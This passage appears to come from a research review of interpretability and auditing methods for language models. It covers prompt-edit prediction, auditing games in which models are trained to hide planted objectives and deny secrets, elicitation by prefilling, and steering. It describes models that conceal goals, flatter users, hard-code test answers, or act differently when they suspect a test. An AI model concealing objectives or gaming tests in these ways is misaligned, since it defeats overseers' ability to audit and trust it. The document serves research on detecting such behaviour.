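The brackets mean rounding down, and "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this error in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the parameters to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The names "max" and "min" apparently misled the model, even though it traced each step of the arithmetic correctly.

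The researchers don't treat the agent's written explanation as the truth, since it may be partly wrong. They use only the measured effects of the edits. Each edit becomes a claim that it would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and anything in between is left out. The investigation of randomNum contains edits of every kind:

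| Edit | Replies with the error (originally 87%) | Change in points | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | 83 | True |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% | 67 | True |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% | 43 | Left out |
| Add a comment that explains the parameters | 73% | 13 | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | 7 | False |

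The wide gap between the thresholds guards against chance differences. If a behaviour occurs half the time, two batches of 30 replies will typically differ by about 13 points even when nothing has changed. The false claims are also reasonable guesses, because the agent thought each of them worth testing. For example, a comment explaining the code could plausibly have made a large difference, but it made little.

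Each investigation yielded up to two true and two false claims. The researchers then removed claims that had vague mechanisms, involved edits whose effects another agent could not reproduce, or involved edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 of the 4,433 claims for Gemma.

### Three tools without uplift

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. They compared this transcript-only predictor with versions that could also make up to five calls to an interpretability tool. An activation oracle answered questions about a stretch of the conversation. An NLA described the activations at up to 32 tokens per call, and a sparse autoencoder listed the 15 strongest features at each of up to 32 tokens, with their labels. The researchers ran the same test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table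 gives the AUROC for the claims about Gemma.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor do better than it did with the transcript alone, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tried hard to overturn this result. They varied the number of tool calls and tokens, restored the claims they had filtered out, repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with and without written reasoning, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings. The tools still gave no improvement after any of these changes.

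Each tool changed the predictor's verdict on roughly 8–16% of claims, usually to "this edit would change nothing". With the NLA, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had none. Overall accuracy fell by about two points.

The NLA's descriptions helped the predictor in some cases and misled it in others. When a user pasted in some decompiled code, Gemma wrongly explained the expression "*&a5" as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The NLA's descriptions mentioned this idea at every token of the explanation and never mentioned decompiled code, so the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association and would make the same mistake without the surrounding code. In another case, Gemma chose a Twitch channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an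 unrelated tool, but the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers. The predictor took the association with famous streamers to be the reason for the choice and wrongly predicted that changing the default would not affect it.

To find out what was missing, the researchers had a language model search the NLA's descriptions for explicit statements that the edited feature caused the behaviour. It found one for only 3 (0.6%) of the 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour. Searching the descriptions at every token, instead of only the tokens the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues were somewhat informative, appearing for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUROC by only 0.001. The descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them.

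### Causes that a model could guess

People who use these tools often defend them as a source of hypotheses that other methods can then test. On this view, testing whether a tool can pick out the right hypothesis does not measure its usefulness. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues therefore took the main published examples, the three debugging cases described earlier and Claude's planned rhymes, and described each behaviour without its cause. They asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, both trained before the NLA paper came out, for their five best guesses at the cause, ten times each.

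In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the ignored calculator result, it was the first guess every time. The hardest case was the reply in Russian to an English prompt, where Opus 4.5 guessed the faulty training data first in 3 of 10 attempts and within three guesses in 6 of 10.

The test was somewhat easy for the models because the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and a model trained after March 2025, when Anthropic published its rhyming experiment, could have read about it. Someone must also still find out which guess on a short list is right. If a capable model can easily list the likely causes, a tool is useful mainly for telling them apart, and in these tests the tools did not help with that. An internal tool might still be useful for searching thousands of conversations for something strange,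 which is a different job.

### Models' accounts of themselves

Asking a model to explain itself takes much less effort than using any of these tools, but there are good reasons to distrust the explanation, and some of them also make it hard to test. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations on different runs, and that asking for an explanation can affect how well a model performs.

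Self-explanations can still help an observer predict a model's decisions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues had models explain their decisions about structured records, and had other models predict the first models' decisions on similar records. The explanations raised prediction accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This amounted to correcting between 11.0% and 36.5% of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. Very weak models explained themselves poorly, but above a modest level of ability, larger models did not reliably explain themselves better.

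An earlier paper by Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), seems to point the other way. Models had the harder task of naming a small change to the input that would reverse their decision. By default, they offered changes that worked but were so large that they explained little. When the changes were smaller, they no longer reversed the decision. The models didn't work out on their own what they would answer after the change, and instructing them to do so didn't significantly improve the results.

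Both findings can be true of the same model. For example, a model might approve loans only for people who earn more than £41,000. If it explains an approval by saying that the income was high, an observer can predict its decision for someone who earns £90,000 or £15,000. But to state the smallest change that would reverse the decision, the model would need the exact threshold.

The odd behaviours that CHIVE collects are harder still to explain. Qwen models' explanations of them did not help any of five predictors. After the models were trained on the pipeline's written explanations, their own explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones, because they had become specific and confident but were often wrong.

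Training on yes/no claims worked better. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave each model one of its own conversations and a proposed edit, and trained it to predict whether the edit would change its behaviour. They used about 37,000 claims for Qwen3-8B and about 40,000 for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had been used to investigate its own behaviour. On new investigations, both came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8 given the same transcript. The training did not target hints, such as a user's stated opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted in every case that removing the opinion would change its moral verdict. After training, it predicted this in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not.

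A model could learn to do this by somehow observing itself or merely by learning how it tends to behave. To distinguish these, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen, and Qwen on the claims about Llama. If models had privileged access to their own computations, each should have predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, but neither had an advantage. Li, Guo and colleagues had found such an advantage for hints with the same two models. The effect may be fragile, or it may need more data to appear when the behaviours are so varied. If it came from a model simulating itself, as suggested earlier, it should also be weaker here, because simulating a whole reply to an edited prompt is much harder.

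### Why the results differ

The studies with positive and null results based their predictions on very different information. Huang and colleagues had activations from the new prompt and a known algorithm to compare them with. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues had two candidate rules and a population of models that had learned one or the other. CHIVE's predictor had only activations from the original prompt, and had to predict how the model would respond to a new prompt. That response depends on the model's parameters, and a description of one activation may contain very little information about them.

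The baselines also differed. Opus 4.8 reached an AUROC of about 0.81 from the transcript alone, while the positive studies compared their methods with confidence scores, probes and training settings. A method can predict much better than a probe and still add nothing to what a careful reader can learn from the transcript.

Huang and colleagues' best method also depends on inserting activations into other runs, whereas CHIVE's predictors could only read them. The restriction makes sense because a predictor that could replace the activations for "max" and "min" with those for "a" and "b" would more or less be running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. But it also means the null result doesn't cover steering or swapping activations. The researchers didn't test attribution graphs either.

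We also don't know how much room for improvement there was. Some effects may be impossible to predict without making the edit. There seems to have been at least a little room, since both trained Qwen models did better than Opus 4.8 on the unfiltered claims, by 0.015 and 0.033 AUROC. But the Qwen models had been trained on tens of thousands of examples of their own behaviour, and most of their advantage came from claims with vague mechanisms.

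The test also covered only behaviours that appeared in at least 30% of replies and had a cause that someone could isolate by editing the prompt. This leaves out the rare failures that testers are most likely to miss. As with hints, someone could also answer the question without any tool by making the edit. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues accept this and argue that it is hard to avoid, since a fair test needs answers that someone can check. They take the tools' failure as a bad sign for cases that nobody can check, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. That seems to me a good reason not to trust a tool's output without other evidence. But the tools may have more to add in such cases, because a transcript can't show a suspicion that the model never writes down.

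The same tools have helped in auditing games, where investigators look for behaviour that others have trained into a model. Investigators can search the activations for concepts that are absent from the prompt, which such training often leaves behind. But with randomNum, the words "max" and "min" are in the prompt, and the observer needs to know whether they affect the model's behaviour.

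## Audits of models with planted behaviours

In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model, so they know what investigators should find. They call the altered model a model organism, by analogy with laboratory animals, and count how often investigators find the behaviour with and without a given tool.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to please reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the four teams knew the objective in advance and three found it. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg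 and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features. Four teams are too few to measure how much the autoencoders added to the other techniques.

People who have learned the answer cannot repeat the audit, but AI agents can, because each run starts without memory of the last one. Bricken and others later had agents find a hidden goal in the same model. Agents also make it practical to compare many tools on many models.

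### Fifty-six models and one agent

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. One version always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

Each behaviour comes in four versions, for a total of 56 models. Half of the models learned their behaviour from transcripts, with 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of these models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. Some models were trained only on replies rewritten so that they did not reveal the behaviour. For the rest, the researchers also penalised the original confessions, which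 made the behaviour harder to uncover by questioning.

The investigator, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the audited model and in most runs had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
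|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need access only to the model's inputs and outputs. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, which may reveal what it has learned to hide when replying as the assistant. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply. These tools did no better than plain chat unless a second language model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results.

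Tools that use the model's internals raised the agent's success rate on some models. The average over five such tools was 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessions, compared with 40.2% for plain chat. The tools made little difference on models trained on transcripts, and they lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessions. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

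This comparison favours the outside methods in two ways. The helper could tailor its prompts to the agent's current suspicion, while the autoencoder and the activation oracle worked from 50 generic prompts. Text completion did best, at up to 86.6%, on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own flaw will probably produce more such documents when it continues raw text. If the flaw arose another way, there might be no such documents to reproduce.

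The success rates do not measure false alarms either. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the agent was not penalised for wrong guesses. An auditor of an ordinary model has to decide whether there is anything to report.

### Evidence that the agent does not use

A tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One planted behaviour is to write code that hard-codes the tests' expected answers. In a model with this behaviour, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent saw this clue but asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of giving the model a problem it could cheat on.

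Agents also neglected useful tools, and never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools misled them. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents spent their time investigating those.

The clearest success for autoencoders involved a model that expresses scepticism about specific proposals to regulate AI. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 using the autoencoder, 14 using the activation oracle and 15 using prefilling with the helper. In the autoencoder runs, the features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked the model about AI policy. But this was one of the 12 models the researchers had used to develop their tools, so it's a weaker test than a model they had kept out of development.

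### Secrets that models use but deny

In AuditBench the investigator had to think of the right questions. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested only whether a tool's output helps an auditor guess a secret from a single exchange. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold". Another follows an instruction written in Base64, an encoding that looks like random characters. The third gives advice that fits the user's gender. The auditor was a smaller language model that was told what kind of secret to look for.

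One of their tools was the logit lens, a simpler version of the Jacobian lens that leaves out the matrix Jₗ. For sparse autoencoders, the researchers had to choose which features to show the auditor, because some features are strongly active on almost any text. They ranked each feature f by

score(f) = average activation of f × log(1/d_f)

where d_f is the share of tokens in a large collection of text on which the feature is active. A feature with an average activation of 10 that is active on half of all tokens scores about 7. One with an activation of only 2 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores about 18, so it ranks higher.

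On ordinary questions, both tools helped the auditor in most settings. Cywiński and colleagues also ran the tools on the original models, which had no secret. The output from these models did not help the auditor, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could partly decode anyway. This control helps rule out that the auditor was just making lucky guesses from a list of suggestive words.

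When the auditor asked for the secret directly, methods that used only inputs and outputs helped more than tools that read activations, though those helped too. The auditor succeeded over 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender when it prefilled the reply with "My secret is:" or had the model write the user's side of the conversation. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, in which case the secret isn't in the activations. The secret word was much harder for every method because training had strongly suppressed it. Prefilling worked better when the prefilled text called for the word in another language.

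These results come from the second version of the experiment. In the first, the training data for two of the three kinds of model contained no unrelated conversations. As a result, the activations of the models with a secret word were biased towards the secret, which made the tools that read activations look unrealistically good. The training data in the second version has ten unrelated examples for every one that teaches the secret.

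### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied this effect in 33 planted models from four families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They ran each planted model and its original on the same 10,000 pieces of web text, unrelated to the planted behaviour. They then averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens.

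To see why averaging helps, suppose that planting changes the activation on a text x like this:

h_planted(x) = h_original(x) + δ + e(x)

Here δ is a shift that is the same on every text, and e(x) varies from text to text. If the values of e(x) are independent and average zero, the mean of 10,000 of them is typically only a hundredth as large as a single one. Averaging leaves δ unchanged, so even a small shift becomes visible.

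The researchers then decoded the shift into words and, separately, added it to the model's activations to see what the model would write. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the decoded words included "culinary". When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model with the added shift wrote a heading about cake baking. An agent that received these results and could send five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 prompts but without these results did so for 39%. The difference was even larger for specific details.

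Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, whatever the text. They tested this on three models by replacing the part of the activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

h̃ = P h_original + (I − P) h_planted

The matrix P keeps only the component along δ, and I − P keeps everything else. Replacing the component along δ made all three models worse at predicting their narrow training data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as we would expect if the shift were a side effect that harms them outside that training data. The third differed so much from its original model that replacing the component along almost any direction did some damage.

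Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data also reduced the shift, even at one unrelated example for every ten, although one model learned the false facts less well as a result. The method is therefore very good at finding traces of narrow training, but a flaw that emerged during broad training might not leave them.

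### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

If these traces make planted behaviours easy to find, audit results should depend on the planting method. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with 61 models of about a billion parameters each. They planted three harmless quirks (false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions). They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed the quirk about equally often when it was relevant. Differences in how easily a tool finds a quirk are therefore unlikely to come from how often the models show it.

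The tools' success still varied widely between training methods, and which method produced the most interpretable model often depended on the quirk. Changing the original model sometimes changed the ranking of methods too, but shuffling the training examples had little effect. Sparse autoencoders gave so little useful information that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

Two more realistic ways of planting a quirk generally made it harder to find. The first uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers commonly apply in the later stages of training. DPO trains a model on pairs of replies, making the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other. Szablewski and colleagues altered some of the pairs used to train OLMo, a model whose training data are public, so that they favoured the quirk, and then repeated the DPO stage. Activation oracles identified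 the quirk in about 11% of attempts on the resulting models.

The second way is distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns from replies written by a model that already has the quirk (the teacher). Activation oracles were right 41.1% of the time on directly trained models and 16.3% on distilled ones. They were right only 6.0% of the time on students whose teacher had learned its quirk by DPO after its ordinary training. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the direct training data have an unnatural style that leaves its own traces in the model, while a student's training data contain the quirk only within ordinary replies. Distillation also takes much less compute than repeating a stage of a model's original training.

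Mixing in unrelated data was less reliable than the earlier work suggested, and it doesn't guarantee a harder or more realistic test. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues tested mixing only on models trained on documents and measured the average shift rather than an oracle's answers, so the two studies don't directly conflict.

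Most of the stronger results also required the original model for comparison. A developer usually has earlier versions of its own model, but the difference between two versions reflects everything that changed in between. An outside auditor may have no earlier version.

### Absent from the prompt or already in it

The traces also help to explain why tools that succeed in auditing games may not help with ordinary behaviour. Suppose an investigator reads the submarine model's activations on a soup recipe and finds a feature for submarines. Nothing in the recipe accounts for the feature, so the investigator can nearly identify the planted behaviour just by noticing that the concept does not belong there.

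The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min" in the randomNum function. A list of active concepts would probably include these names along with the rest of the script, but it would not show which concepts the answer depended on. This fits the finding in *Would this change your answer?* that the three tools gave no uplift.

Models with planted behaviours can test this explanation if the planted cause is also in the prompt. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts that appear in every prompt. Each model's hidden rule depended on one to four of these facts. An agent saw ten examples of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then had to predict further decisions.

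Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit, even though narrow training had planted the rules. Gradient-based methods, which estimate how much the decision would change if each fact changed slightly, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradients tracked which facts affected the decision, while the other tools' outputs mostly reflected which facts were present and their values. Planting a behaviour is therefore not enough to make it easy to identify. It seems to matter more whether the investigator is looking for a concept that is out of place or for how a decision depends on facts that are expected to be there.

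The gains from gradients appeared only in models that could not, or would not, explain themselves. Zhong and colleagues had trained some models to give the true reason for each decision, some to give a false one and some to give none. When the reasons were true, simply asking for them worked at least as well as any tool. They express the general point as a bound:

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

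A is the best accuracy achievable with the information in brackets. D is the set of example decisions, V is the model's own explanation and W is the tool's output. I measures the information W adds about the decision Y on a new case X, beyond what D, V and X already provide. If the tool only repeats the answer the model would have given when asked, I is zero and the tool cannot improve the prediction. When an auditing game compares a tool with a poor questioner, the tool may therefore appear to add information that a better questioner could have obtained.

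### Damage from planting

Planting a behaviour can also harm a model's other abilities. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the models from Pando and found that their chat ability had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's score. The models' written reasoning was also easy to tell apart from the original's. One model, trained to answer only "yes" or "no", gave no reason when asked for one. A test on such a model can underestimate what an auditor would learn by asking a model for its reasons.

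Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models with DPO, which restored much of the general ability they had lost. The logit lens became better at recovering the hidden rules mainly in the models whose general abilities had improved most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the logit lens failed in some cases because the models were damaged.

They also built a more realistic set of models from medical exam questions. One recommends lower doses for Asian patients, another favours aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third tends to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis. Real medical models could plausibly pick up such biases from their training data. To limit the damage, the researchers trained a model to have the bias and then moved its parameters part of the way back towards the original:

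W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_biased

The bias is at full strength at q = 1 and gone at q = 0. In one model with the age bias, reducing q to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent, while medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning moved closer to the original model's. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too rare for the model to be useful. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in general chat data, because it made the model's reasoning less like the original's in all six of their comparisons.

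The question states the patient's race, age or sex, so these biases are more like ordinary causes of a model's behaviour than a submarine in a recipe is. An auditing agent received ten examples of each bias and investigated 163 models. All three tools that use the model's internals helped with the race bias, but steering made the results worse for the age bias. Tools can therefore sometimes help when the trigger is in the prompt, which partly counts against the explanation above. In one model with the race bias, the Jacobian lens listed words such as "minimal" beside the patient's race, which revealed both the trigger and the model's preference for cautious treatment. However, when the agent could only ask questions, its success closely followed how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning.

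Greater realism did not always make the biases harder to find. Readings revealed more about the race bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat ability.

### What planted behaviours are still good for

Planted behaviours remain the best way to measure how often a tool misses something. They also allow controls that are otherwise hard to arrange, such as running the tool on the same model without the planted behaviour, or testing one behaviour planted in several ways. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that every comparison include models trained by several methods that show the behaviour equally often. A tool that succeeds on all of these models would be more convincing than one that succeeds on a single well-known model.

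Zhong and colleagues argue that failures are also informative, because a tool that can't find a simple rule in a small model under favourable conditions is unlikely to find a subtle one in a large model. This argument is reasonable as long as planting a behaviour makes it easier to find, as it does when narrow training leaves a constant trace. It is weaker when planting has damaged the model, since the same tool might work better on an undamaged one. To interpret a failure, researchers therefore need to check the model's general abilities as well as its planted behaviour.

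## Experiments in changing behaviour through internals

A developer who wants a model to behave differently can give it new instructions, train it further, or change its activations while it runs. Changing activations takes some knowledge of the model's internals, so it is only worth doing if it has some advantage over prompting and ordinary training, such as better results, fewer side effects, or helping the developer predict what a round of training will do.

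### The steering formula

Most steering experiments use the same formula:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is a direction of length 1, and α is the strength. A negative α weakens whatever v represents. Researchers often make the change at every token.

The simplest way to find v is to average the activations on texts that contain a concept, do the same for texts that don't, and subtract:

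v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

The researcher then rescales the result to length 1. Alternatively, v can be the weights of a linear probe, a feature's column of W_d from a sparse autoencoder, or a vector trained directly to make the steered model more likely to write text containing the concept. Only the autoencoder needs no labelled examples, but someone still has to pick the right feature.

Suppose the activation h has length 100 and the steering vector v has length 1 and is at right angles to h. Adding v at a strength of 20 turns the activation by about 11 degrees, and a strength of 100 turns it by 45. At the higher strength, the later layers may never have received a similar activation during training, so the model's text tends to deteriorate. A fair comparison of steering methods therefore has to measure both text quality and the strength of the effect.

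### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made such a comparison on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, steering at two layers of each. For each layer, it used 500 concepts taken from the labels of Gemma Scope features. A language model wrote the training texts that contained each concept, and the models under test produced the texts without it. Each concept had 144 examples, counting both kinds.

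The steered model had to work the concept into its reply to an unrelated instruction. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), which builds on the same data, gives an example in which the user asks for the minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire* and the concept is online gambling and casinos. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f), and combined them:

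score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A reply with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any mark is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent, relevant reply that never mentions gambling scores 0. The researchers chose the best strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The table shows averages over both models.

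| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning, best version (LoReFT) | 0.741 | – |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

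LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains small extra matrices. ReFT-r1 is the researchers' own method, which trains one direction for both tasks. On the smaller model, ReFT-r1 came fairly close to prompting, but on the larger one, prompting scored about 1.07 and ReFT-r1 at most 0.63. Prompting's lead on the larger model does not seem to be due to chance, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) obtained 1.079 with its own prompts.

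The autoencoder did badly even though every concept on the list came from the label of one of its features. Many of those labels may be poor, and Wu and colleagues accept that this explains part of the result. But when they used labelled examples to choose a better feature, detection improved greatly and steering did not. Linear probes were nearly the best method for detection and among the worst for steering. Later layers do not necessarily respond to a direction that separates two kinds of text. The detection test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

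Prompting had one large advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants a reply about casinos, but it matters more when a user may talk the model out of its instructions, or when instructions would defeat their own purpose, as with a model that suspects it is being tested. Nanda cites simple steering as the method that worked best in the testing case.

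### Choosing features by their effects

Later work found that the autoencoders had performed poorly partly because of how people chose the features. According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), the texts that activate a feature are a poor guide to how well it steers, and its influence on the output is a much better one. Choosing features this way closed most of the gap with the simple baselines. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour was not the best strategy.

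Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with tags people gave their own posts on Stack Exchange forums about subjects such as cooking and physics. They looked for features active on posts with a given tag and kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features worked about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompting.

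This is good evidence against the claim that autoencoder features can't steer. It is less helpful to a developer who starts from a particular concept, because Jørgensen and Hansen began with whichever concepts had the best-matching features. They also found that filtering features by their effect on the output helped only modestly, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 result. Perhaps the filter added little because features that match a human tag very closely tend to steer well already. They don't recommend the method for products because they regard steering as controlled damage to the model.

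In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from the dictionary alone which features would be easy to steer, because trying every feature at many strengths takes a lot of compute. They measured how many other feature directions lie close to a given one. This measure predicted the required strength with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.82, depending on the model and layer. Its predictions were worse in deep layers.

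Small gains on such benchmarks need careful interpretation. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) reports that its sparse method had the best AxBench-style score at five of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills, but at one of those levels it won by only 1.399 to 1.389. Finding the best steering strength for every concept also differs from running a system on one setting, so *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) fixes the setting and checks control, general ability and robustness together.

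### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Anthropic's Jack Lindsey and others introduced in 2025, apply the difference of means to character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. The method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language:

1. A language model turns the description into prompts, with replies that show the trait and replies that show its opposite.
2. The model under study reads the replies, and a program averages its activations over each group at every layer.
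3. The difference between the two averages is a candidate vector for that layer.
4. The researchers steer with each candidate and keep the layer where it changes the trait most.

Projecting a new activation h onto the trait's vector v (h · v) measures how strongly the trait is present, and subtracting v from the activations while the model writes suppresses the trait.

These directions seem to last through training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors taken from early training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B still steered the finished chat model. However, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) argues that such vectors are better for showing what training has encouraged than for adjusting it. For some traits, the standard procedure found no usable direction, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model could recover one.

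### Predicting the effect of training

The more unusual use of persona vectors is to predict how a set of training data will change a model's character. For each training prompt x, the researchers compare the reply y in the data with the reply y₀ that the model would have written itself:

score = average of [h(x, y) − h(x, y₀)] · v

Both activations come from the model before training. If the replies in the data average 1.4 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own replies average 0.2, the score is 1.2, and fine-tuning on the data should make the model more sycophantic. The score predicts the model's general tendency after training, not what it will say in any one reply. It is useful because it can be calculated before there is a trained model to test.

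Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested a harder version of this prediction on a large scale. They trained four base models to follow single values taken from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and measured what happened to the models' other values. If a model favoured a value in a share a of conflicts before training and a′ afterwards, the effect was

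G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a) / a otherwise

A rise from 60% to 80% gives a score of 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining gap to 100%, and a fall from 60% to 30% gives −0.5. The scores cover 49 trained values and 66 measured values, with two training methods.

To predict G, they made a vector for each value and assumed that training on one value would help another if their vectors were similar. The best methods based on activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave a correlation of 0.05, and comparing the text of example replies gave one in between. No symmetric measure of similarity could have exceeded about 0.89, because training on honesty, for example, may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

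The activations clearly added something here, even though the vectors came from generic examples rather than the actual training data. But a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The text baselines also used small embedding models, and none of the five methods compared involved prompting a capable language model for a forecast. In the earlier tests on edited prompts, the tools added nothing beyond a baseline of that kind.

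Other attempts in 2026 got the direction of a change right more often than its size:

- *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tries to predict hidden changes from training data without training the model. In one task, it predicted that Qwen2.5-32B would show a behaviour in 23.2% of cases, and after training the figure was 63.4%. Searches of the data by keyword or meaning predicted 0%. On two other models, the method took between about a tenth and a quarter of the GPU time of actual training.
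- *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) sorted training examples by a trait score. Training on the 10,000 highest-scoring examples passed on the behaviour in about 36% of cases, compared with 31% for random examples. The models trained on random examples had nevertheless ended up *further* along the trait's direction (2.12, compared with 1.79 and 1.86).
- *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured how fine-tuning on each of 24 traits moved a model's activations. About half of each movement was a drift common to all the fine-tuned models. After removing it, traits with opposite effects on behaviour were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs.

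The third result shows that training on one trait doesn't necessarily suppress another just because their vectors point in different directions.

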